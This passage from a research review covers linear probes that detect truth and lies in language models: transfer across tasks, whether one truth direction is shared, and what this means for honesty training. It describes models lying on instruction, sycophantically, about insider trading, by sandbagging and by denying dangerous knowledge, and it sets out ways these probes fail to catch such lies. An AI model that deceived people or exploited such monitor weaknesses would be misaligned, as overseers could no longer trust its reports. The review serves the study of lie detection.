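Accuracy stops at about 70% partly because a probe can only use information the model has learned, and the model hasn't learned the answer to every question. Adding the test datasets to the training data improved the mass-mean probe by only about one point. It did almost as well without seeing those tasks, which fits a shared direction. The logistic-regression probe gained ten points, to 79%, and most of that gain presumably came from features specific to each dataset. One possible weakness is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers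 for many datasets. A probe might therefore learn to tell GPT-4's invented answers from the originals, and this would carry over to any test set whose false answers had the same origin. Liu and colleagues also joined activations from several places in the model into one long vector, so their direction does not belong to any single layer.

They also fine-tuned all of Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers were correct, then applied the old probes, unchanged, to the new model. The probes' accuracy rose by four to six points. At least in this case, training a model on truth preserved its old truth direction and moved true and false answers further apart along it. However, the model was learning to judge answers, and honesty training would have to change what it says.

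### Why one direction might form

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model learns to track truth without being told which sentences are true, because false statements tend to appear together. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

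They built a model small enough to analyse completely. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example would be "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A wrong first attribute thus warns the model that the second will be random as well. When there are very many possible attributes, a model that uses this warning saves

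−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the last token. That is a whole bit when half of the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model has one layer, which averages the tokens so far after multiplying them by a matrix W. Write e for the vector that stands for a token as input and u for the vector that makes the model predict a token. Training shapes W so that it does two things, shown here with all coefficients set to 1:

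W e(France) = −e(France) + u(Paris)

W e(Paris) = e(France) − u(Paris)

The subject cancels itself and calls up its correct attribute. The attribute calls up the subject it belongs to and cancels the prediction of itself. When the text says that the capital of France is Paris, the two results add up to zero. If it says Rome, the second result is e(Italy) − u(Rome), and the sum is

−e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome)

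with a squared length of 4. So a true pair leaves nothing behind and a false pair leaves a remainder.

That remainder is different for every false pair, so no linear probe can detect it yet. The next operation, normalisation, divides the activation by its length. Suppose the first coordinate of every activation is fixed at 1, with true pairs at (1, 0) and false pairs at (1, 2) or (1, −2). The true point lies between the two false ones, so no straight line can separate it from both. Normalisation leaves the true point at (1, 0) but moves the false ones to about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), so a cut-off at 0.7 on the first coordinate now separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their model has a linear truth direction only after normalisation.

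Normalisation also changes what the model predicts next. After a true pair, the activation is short, so dividing by its length amplifies everything else in it, including the prediction that Churchill was British. The remainder after a false pair makes the activation longer, so normalisation weakens that prediction. The truth signal is therefore readable at the second subject, before the model produces the second attribute, as it would have to be to influence a lie.

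In a version where the whole model was trainable and 99% of texts were true, the model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly, and only after about 7,500 batches. It did not appear when every text was true.

Llama 3 8B behaves in some ways as the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones, and adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to make it more likely again. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label normally marks events reported as not having happened, so an article that correctly reports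 two cancelled meetings could receive it twice without containing a falsehood.

The bigger gap is that the small model includes only one relation between subjects and attributes. The experiments that trained larger transformers on real facts also used one relation at a time. The mechanism explains why truth might become linear, but not why geography and medicine should share a direction. Whether they do probably depends on the training texts. A single record of reliability is useful for prediction if people who are wrong about vaccines also tend to be wrong about history, but separate records predict better if those people are right about everything else. Because the record concerns a source's reliability, the theory is close to the learned-character view.

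### From false statements to lies

Everything so far concerns statements that a model reads. Honesty training needs a direction that is also present when the model itself lies. Bürger and colleagues tested this with 26 role-play scenarios, each in a version with an incentive to lie and a version without one. In one of them, Llama 3 8B plays an estate agent who is asked about pests, and only one version of the prompt says that the house has termites. From 208 replies, Bürger sorted out 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths by hand. The classifiers had trained only on simple factual statements:

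| Classifier | Unseen topics | Role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
| General truth direction plus a correction for "not" | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Probably the best single result for the shared-direction view is that a direction learned from sentences about cities and chemical elements can detect an estate agent's lie. Logistic regression comes first in the column for unseen topics but falls well behind on the lies, so that column doesn't predict this result. The test is flawed, however, because its lies and truths came from different prompts, so a classifier could respond to the situation as well as to the lie. In a stricter later test, von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs. Many of the eight earlier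 probes they tried failed on these replies, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers followed the same prompt.

The claim that larger models have a cleaner truth direction has held up better, at least for lies told on request. *Did you lie?* covers four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, and 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie. Both probes did much worse on 13 models whose deceptive behaviour came from training.

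Two studies from 2026 report nearly perfect transfer, but both also show that a probe can easily achieve this without detecting truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two copies of each of five models, fine-tuning one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then trained a probe to distinguish the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one. When trained on TruthfulQA and tested on school and university exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the probe had an AUROC above 0.99 in four models and 0.91 in the smallest, Pythia 1.4B.

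But the probe was comparing two different models. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned pairs of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those apart just as well, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning leaves a fingerprint, and a probe that detects it will transfer to any set of questions, because the same two copies answer them all. Zolfaghari replies that the fingerprint direction has little in common with the honesty direction, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This is weak evidence that the honesty probe isn't detecting a fingerprint, since each pair of copies could have its own, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

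When Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. She concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the questions. That is hard to reconcile with its success on exam questions that share no wording with TruthfulQA. She also doesn't claim that the dishonest copies knew the right answers, so their errors may not be lies in the sense used here. In the original models, before fine-tuning, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, which is a more realistic estimate of how well a linear probe separates correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA.

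Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, prompted unmodified models to lie. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe trained on lies about any one of three subjects (geography, science or history) separated lies from honest answers about the other two with an AUROC of 1.0. However, each subject had only 12 facts. Every lie also followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than the lies.

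He therefore added a second way of getting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to invent a falsehood and make the user believe it. To compare models of different sizes, he described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one game in one model and tested on the other game in another model had an average AUROC of 0.82, or 0.87 when both models were from the same family.

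This is much better than chance and a fairer measure of transfer than the perfect scores. Prompt length may account for some of it. In the transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 with the fiction game alone, padding the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to almost 0, though Nyoma suspects the padding itself disturbed Phi-3. Both games also instruct the model to produce a falsehood, so a probe that detected only the instruction would also score well on this test.

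## The case that different lies are represented separately

The argument for separate representations starts from the fact that a model needs different mechanisms to judge different statements. It has to recall a fact to decide whether Paris is in France and do a sum to decide whether 37 + 15 = 52, and nothing in training obviously forces it to represent both results along the same direction in activation space. Lies also differ in motive and subject. A model may lie because it was instructed to, to stay in a role, or to avoid helping with something dangerous, and it may lie about the world or about itself.

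Those who argue that different lies are represented separately mostly cite probe results. On many datasets, a probe trained on part of the data classifies the rest almost perfectly, while a probe trained on other data fails. They conclude that the activations contain the information needed to classify each dataset, but along a different direction for each kind of statement or lie.

### Different skills

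In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, and trained probes to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, a probe on the token that carries the answer ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths. Probes on the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, reached 0.76 and 0.72.

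Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets, counting a reversed probe as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but this may not reflect a shared direction. A model often gives its wrong answers lower output scores, so those scores alone can identify some of them. A detector that used only the lowest output score among the answer's tokens did about as well as most of the transferred probes. The exceptions were transfers between datasets that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Transfer between trivia and maths worked better in one direction than the other, for reasons they could not explain. They conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms.

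They also found that a model can encode whether an answer is correct without using that information to choose its answer. When a probe chose among 30 sampled answers to the same question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories where the model usually answered wrongly or inconsistently. So even within one skill, a direction that a probe can read may not control the model's answers.

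Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, measured the angles between probes of this kind in three small models, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the pairs with higher similarity transferred better (r = 0.59). They also trained sparse probes, which put zero weight on most of the numbers in an activation. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes overlapped on fewer than 15% of the numbers with non-zero weights. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports even lower similarities. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine similarities between the directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA were mostly below 0.17 and never above 0.31.

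These angles are weaker evidence of separate representation than the word "orthogonal" suggests. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is much closer than two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, whose cosine would typically be about 0.02. Perpendicular probes can also detect the same thing. If two numbers in the activation always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, yet both rank every answer in the same order. Sparse probes are especially prone to this because their training tends to keep one of two interchangeable numbers and drop the other.

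The transfer tests are better evidence. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh. On average, these probes classified 52% of the right answers as correct, but also 34% of the wrong ones. No weighted combination of the six single-task probes matched a probe trained on the seventh task. This counts against a shared direction, because combining probes should strengthen what they have in common and dilute their differences. But six tasks may be too few. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on 41 datasets, and it was about 70% accurate on unseen kinds of task.

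### Difficulty, instructions and position

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses nine tasks of varying difficulty, in which the model reads statements rather than giving answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, truth became readable in the early to middle layers for facts about cities, but only in much later layers for arithmetic. Yet at layer 25, a probe trained on single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city facts, so recall and calculation seem to share a direction at that layer, at least in easy cases.

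Probes transferred poorly to claims that required the model to keep count. To check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", the model only has to look at each city. A probe trained on such two-city claims scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. Sentence length may explain some of that gap. With sums of three operations, there was little to transfer, because even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct.

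The same study compared statements on their own with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple city facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. Adding a question also improved transfer from arithmetic to city facts. Probes trained on sums with two operations, which had transferred poorly without a question, reached 0.96 with one.

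A model may encode the same information differently when it is about to give a verdict than when it is just reading. This is a simpler explanation than the odd conclusion that the model has one notion of truth for Paris when someone asks about it and another when nobody does. If so, perpendicular directions do not always mean separate notions of truth. For honesty training, the directions that matter are those present when the model is about to answer.

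How well a probe detects lies also depends on where in the conversation it is applied. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short conversations in which an assistant tells a truth or a lie. They wrote the replies themselves, so the models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, processed the lies but did not generate them. Probes trained on the plain statements transferred well to conversations that ended on the lie, even for topics left out of training. Those probes and probes trained on the short conversations both transferred very poorly when small talk followed the lie.

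Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every conversation with a phrase asking the model to judge whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly, though transfer between some of the short formats got slightly worse. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the improvement came from making all the inputs end alike. The lie was the same with or without the small talk, so the original failure shows that the last token no longer carried the signal in the same form, not that the model represents lies in long conversations separately.

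### Different motives

The examples so far are errors, or false sentences that someone else wrote. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, got models to give false answers by changing only the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B had to label statements "True" or "False" as an honest assistant, as an ordinary one or as a dishonest one. On simple affirmative statements its accuracy was 97% in the first two roles and 10% in the dishonest one. (Mistral 7B mostly ignored the instruction to deceive and stayed 92% accurate.)

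The activations were compared using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The honest and ordinary prompts produced similar features, while the dishonest prompt produced quite different ones. For city facts in Llama, this difference grew sharply around layers 10 to 15. This fits the idea that a model has a distinct internal state when it lies, but the prompts also contained different words, which must account for some of the change.

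Linear probes could predict the model's answer under all three instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the model still represents the facts when told to lie, and that later layers switch the answer. However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction. If a model obeys an instruction to lie, its answer is the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the truth direction stays the same, rotates or reverses when the model lies.

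Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) provides a wider range of lies, sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of its datasets, after training them on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of truthful and dishonest replies. The table gives AUROC for a logistic-regression probe at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The lies used to train this probe were plain fabrications. The last column gives the score of a probe trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half.

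| Lie in the test set | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a question about weapons or hacking | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

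The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because its probes read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?" But probes trained on DolusChat did no better when they read the same activations, scoring 0.55, 0.29, 0.44 and 0.12 at 66% depth.

Moustafa and colleagues tried several ways to improve transfer. Probes that could use combinations of features gave no consistent gain. Neither did replacing the activations of Gemma 2 27B with 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features. They also trained probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best type depended on the test set and the layer, and training on a mixture of all three was never best.

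A probe perpendicular to the relevant direction would score near 0.5, which is chance. The probes that scored 0.13 and 0.14 did much worse than chance because they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Liars' Bench reports a similar score, 0.12, for one of its probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. If they are right, the two kinds of lie do share a line in activation space but point in opposite directions along it, and penalising one could encourage the other.

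Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried to match probes to types of deception. They trained probes to tell whether a factual statement follows an honest or a dishonest instruction. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets not used for training. A probe trained with a generic pair of instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best all-round probe, chosen using small samples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, and probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

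The 0.797 figure is too high, because the researchers chose the best of 16 probes by its score on the test data, and the top scorer will look good partly by luck. In one check, the probe that scored best on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. In another, which used artificial datasets for each type, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, against 3 expected by chance. So matching does help, though less reliably than the reported gain suggests.

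Six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, also detected much the same thing, with scores that correlated at 0.84 or more. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly share a signal of deceptive intent. The results therefore don't show that each type of lie has a separate representation.

They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the subject of the facts explained 2.5%. The design favours a result in which motive appears to matter more than topic, because each probe learns only to distinguish the two instructions.

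### What a failed transfer can mean

One of the generic probe's mistakes suggests another explanation for these failures. The prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The probe may have been detecting that the answer went against the instruction.

Suppose a model has a shared truth direction t and a separate direction c for following instructions. If the honest answers in the training data also follow instructions, the probe learns t + c. In a test where the lies follow instructions and the honest answers don't, the two differ along t − c. If c is longer than t, the probe ranks the lies above the honest answers, even though the model has a shared truth direction. Polarity causes the same problem with negated statements, with the polarity-sensitive direction in place of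 c.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for such mixtures with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality, and the model also answered the same questions as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, each reply followed its own prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. In the second, both replies followed the character's prompt. These are average AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

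| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Similar data, principal component analysis | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 |

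The training data for the first two probes differed by only one word in the instructions, yet one probe fell below chance and the other performed fairly well. Both were tested on the same model and the same lies, so the weaker probe must have failed because of how the researchers built it, including the method and the layer.

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, plus questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. In those added examples, the lie is the reply that follows the instructions, which cancels c just as negated statements cancel polarity. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 in all three models tested, even though none of the 15 characters appeared in its training data. A linear probe with better training data can therefore detect the lies that the older probes failed on.

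Compliance may also explain the reversed scores on Liars' Bench. When a model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous, its answer resembles an ordinary refusal, while the honest answer admits to knowledge that safety training discourages it from sharing. A probe that associates honesty with obedience would score the denial as more honest than the admission. The DolusChat probe does make that association, with an AUROC of 0.03 on the test where truth and obedience conflict.

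But the new probe only partly supports the shared-direction view. It reads the end-of-reply token, which comes too late to have caused the lie. The characters' lies are all about the outside world, not the model's own knowledge or goals. There are probably other confounders too. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed to expose confounders, but it scored only 0.17 when both replies followed the same prompt.

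The labels are also a problem. Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. label answers as right or wrong, and many of the wrong answers may be plain errors rather than lies. Their probes may measure something like confidence, which could easily work differently in biology and arithmetic. The results are decent evidence that models represent their errors in several ways, but only indirect evidence about lies.

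Datasets of supposed lies may also be mislabelled. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far are useful but not enough. For instance, when a model denies having dangerous knowledge, it could be giving a learned refusal with no belief behind it. A lie detector would then be right not to flag the denial, but the benchmark would count this as a failure. High scores are also doubtful, since a probe can score well by detecting whatever habit produced the labelled responses.

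### What the view predicts for training

If a model represents different lies separately, training against the lies that developers sample should reduce those lies and similar ones, but leave the rest about as frequent as before. A penalty for lying about refunds might also reduce lies about delivery dates, which involve a similar task and motive. It should do little to stop a model from hiding what it knows about hacking.

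How far honesty training spreads from one lie to another depends on the angle between their honesty directions. In the idealised case of matched pairs, training adds η (θ · x) g to the layer's output, where θ is the honesty direction for the common lie. If another lie has an honesty direction θ′ of the same length, training separates its honest and dishonest activations in proportion to θ · θ′, compared with θ · θ for the common lie. If the backward signals also match, the effect on the other lie, as a fraction of the effect on the common lie, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

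Suppose training cuts the common lie from 50% to 1%, and honesty directions differ about as much as the correctness directions above. Another lie that also starts at 50% would fall to 9% if the cosine between their directions is 0.5, to 19% if it is 0.31, and to 31% if it is 0.17. So training could still transfer usefully between directions that researchers describe as nearly orthogonal.

If Moustafa and colleagues are right that the two kinds of lie have opposite representations, the cosine between them is negative, and training a model not to fabricate should make it more likely to deny dangerous knowledge it has. If their probes tracked compliance instead, this training might not have this effect.

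## The case for truth directions of many degrees of generality

A probe trained on facts about cities can detect an estate agent's lie, but a probe trained on fabrications ranks denials of dangerous knowledge backwards. These results are compatible on the spectrum view, which holds that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality and that a probe's training data determine which it picks up. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this view in February 2026, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B.

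### Five kinds of truth, two kinds of lie

They started with definitional truths ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical ones ("Paris is the capital of France"), logical ones ("99 < 100"), fictional ones ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all but the ethical claims, and made false versions by adding a negation, changing a number or swapping in a wrong detail. The ethical set pairs a short description of an action with the reply "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Llama processed these answers as replies that an assistant had already given, and did not generate any of them itself.

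Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues took the sycophantic lies from Llama's own answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They first recorded its answer to each question, then asked again with the biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor, who favoured a particular option. If Llama dropped its original answer to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user favoured the answer Llama had already given. Llama agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

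Llama gave way only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had been unsure or wrong. Some of these cases may be changes of mind rather than lies, since it is reasonable to defer to a physics professor when in doubt. The results were similar for only the questions that Llama had first answered correctly, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The expectation-inverted set has about 600 examples in which the context calls for a falsehood, much as it does when a user tells the model to deceive. It tests whether a probe detects literal truth or honesty in context. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also used three existing deception benchmarks, in which a model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, hides insider trading, or deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging).

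Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Transfer in the other direction was also poor, with a probe trained on sycophancy scoring 0.60 on definitions. A single probe trained on all the domains, however, performed well on all of them, including both kinds of lie.

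The joint probe may still be only a sum of unrelated truth directions. Its training data also included sycophancy, so its success on sycophancy is little evidence of how well it would detect kinds of lies missing from that data.

### Comparing probes on the data that matter

In the same experiments, the ordinary cosine between two probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. Llama's activations have 8,192 numbers, but on these datasets they varied mainly along fewer than 200 directions. A large part of a probe's weight vector can therefore lie along directions in which the data hardly vary. That part barely affects the probe's scores but counts fully toward the cosine.

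Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. For a probe u trained on one dataset and a probe v trained on the target dataset, it is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. This is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores across the target data. If both probes rank the examples in much the same way, the value is high, even if their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular.

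Suppose activations have two coordinates. In the target dataset, true statements average (3, 0) and false ones average (−3, 0), and within each group each coordinate has variance 1. The best probe for this dataset is v = (1, 0). Another probe learned u = (1, 3) because the second coordinate was also correlated with truth in its training data. The ordinary cosine between u and v is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

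Over the whole target dataset, the first coordinate has a variance of 10, made up of 9 from the gap between the groups and 1 from the spread within them. The second has a variance of 1. So

MCS = 10 / (√19 × √10) ≈ 0.73

Now change one thing and let the second coordinate have a variance of 100. The first term under the square roots becomes 910, and the similarity drops to 0.10. If the scores within each group follow a normal distribution, the AUROC of u depends only on the gap between its average scores divided by their spread. It falls from 0.91 to 0.56:

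| | Second coordinate steady | Second coordinate noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis cosine | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| AUROC of u on the target | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Across the pairs of real datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found between tasks are therefore poor evidence of separate representations, although the failed transfers they found still support that conclusion.

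In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread within each group. With equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed scores, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the target dataset is easily separable, the Mahalanobis cosine approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both curves are S-shaped and bend in nearly the same way, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line, roughly

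AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS

The line flattens near the top. It predicts 0.91 and 0.56 for the two cases in the example. The relationship also held for other models and layers, and for probes unrelated to truth, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every setting.

This derivation also makes the 98% less impressive. When the target probe separates its own data almost perfectly, its scores are nearly the same as the true and false labels. The Mahalanobis cosine then measures how well the other probe's scores match those labels, so it accurately measures transfer without explaining it. Computing it requires labelled examples from the target, so it can't be used to predict whether a probe will detect a lie that nobody has sampled.

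A low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that training will fail to transfer, either. In the idealised case of matched pairs, training shifts the layer's output in proportion to the score θ · x. If θ is (1, 3), the average scores of the true and false groups differ by 6 whether the second coordinate is steady or noisy, so to first order, training adds the same average separation in both cases. But it would push about 17% of the individual falsehoods the wrong way in the steady case and 46% in the noisy one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 could therefore be too noisy to detect lies even though training has some average effect along its direction.

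### Erasing truth in stages

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues isolated directions of different generality by training a series of probes, ablating each probe's direction from the activations before training the next. They first trained probes on all domains together until they had five general directions. They then looked for directions shared by only some of the domains, and finally for four directions in each single domain.

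The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on the insider-trading examples. The later general directions also did well across domains. Most of the directions found last worked only on their own domain and were near chance on the rest.

The number of general directions helps to answer the objection that a general direction is only a sum. Take the earlier example of perpendicular directions t₁ for cities and t₂ for chemistry, with nothing else separating true from false. A pooled probe finds some mixture a t₁ + b t₂, with a and b positive. Any further direction w must be perpendicular to that mixture, so

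a (w · t₁) = −b (w · t₂)

If each domain has only one truth direction, and w ranks statements about cities correctly, then w must rank statements about chemistry backwards. A second general direction would be impossible, let alone a fifth, so this simplest version of the separate-representations view can't be right. But each domain might have several redundant directions, and successive pooled probes could then find different sums of these directions.

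The second procedure completely removes one kind of truth using LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues. LEACE makes the average activations for true and false statements of that kind equal, so linear probes can't detect the difference. After erasing each of the five kinds in turn, the researchers retrained their probes on the altered activations. Probes for the remaining kinds were still perfect on their own data, but they transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the kind erased and the kind used for training.

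The domains share some directions, because erasing one kind changed how well the others transferred, but they don't all rely on a single direction, because no erasure ruined every probe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. The fit included a penalty that favours few subspaces, so the exact numbers are less convincing than the pattern of probe failures.

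### A few components that transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, suggests that a probe can fail on new lies even when its training data contain the information needed to detect them. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the other deception benchmarks. They described each activation by its coordinates along the first 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them.

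They then built up a small set of components, at each step adding the one that most improved the probe on the target lies. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data. These are its AUROCs on two targets, a false report about insider trading and sandbagging:

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Role-play data, about 15 selected components | 0.93 | 0.83 |
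| Target data, 100 components | 0.94 | 0.87 |

On the insider-trading report, the selected components did nearly as well as training on the target could. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse. So did choosing the ones the original probe relied on most, which suggests that it had learned mainly features of the role-play scenarios.

The selection used labelled examples of the target lies, so these scores are an upper limit on what a developer could get without them. To select components without such examples, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each component from the text that activated it most and least, and to rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components scored 0.88 on the insider-trading report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the best selection. On sandbagging they scored 0.66 and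 closed only 25% of the gap. Several of the useful components seemed to distinguish denial or deflection from giving details, and although liars often deny or deflect, honest people do too.

The selected components also differed across the three benchmarks tested. Only five were chosen for two benchmarks, and none for all three. This fits directions of intermediate generality better than a single shared direction, though a greedy search can choose different components that work about equally well. The study covers one model and one training set, and it didn't test whether any of the components affect what the model says.

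### Specific directions steer better

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues did run such a test on their own directions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of one truth direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The difference rose by 0.05 on average with the 14 domain-specific directions and fell by 0.07 with the general direction. If the model had originally favoured the correct answer by 80 to 20, these changes would give about 81 to 19 and 79 to 21, respectively. The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely and increased the wrong one more.

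The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model was already confident of the right answer. Steering had little effect when the model favoured the wrong answer, so these directions strengthened correct answers but corrected few wrong ones.

This makes it less likely that honesty training could work through a general direction, because it suggests that a direction can be used to detect truth everywhere without controlling whether the model's output is true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a universal direction may be a sum of specific directions, with only the specific ones affecting the output. If so, a developer could use the general direction to monitor for lies but would have to train against each kind of lie separately.

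However, the test favoured the specific directions, because it asked about facts and most of those directions came from datasets of facts. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The questions gave the model no reason to lie, so the test measured whether steering helps the model choose a fact, not whether it makes the model say what it believes. A direction that reduced lying could easily fail to improve trivia answers.

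### Post-training changes the overlaps

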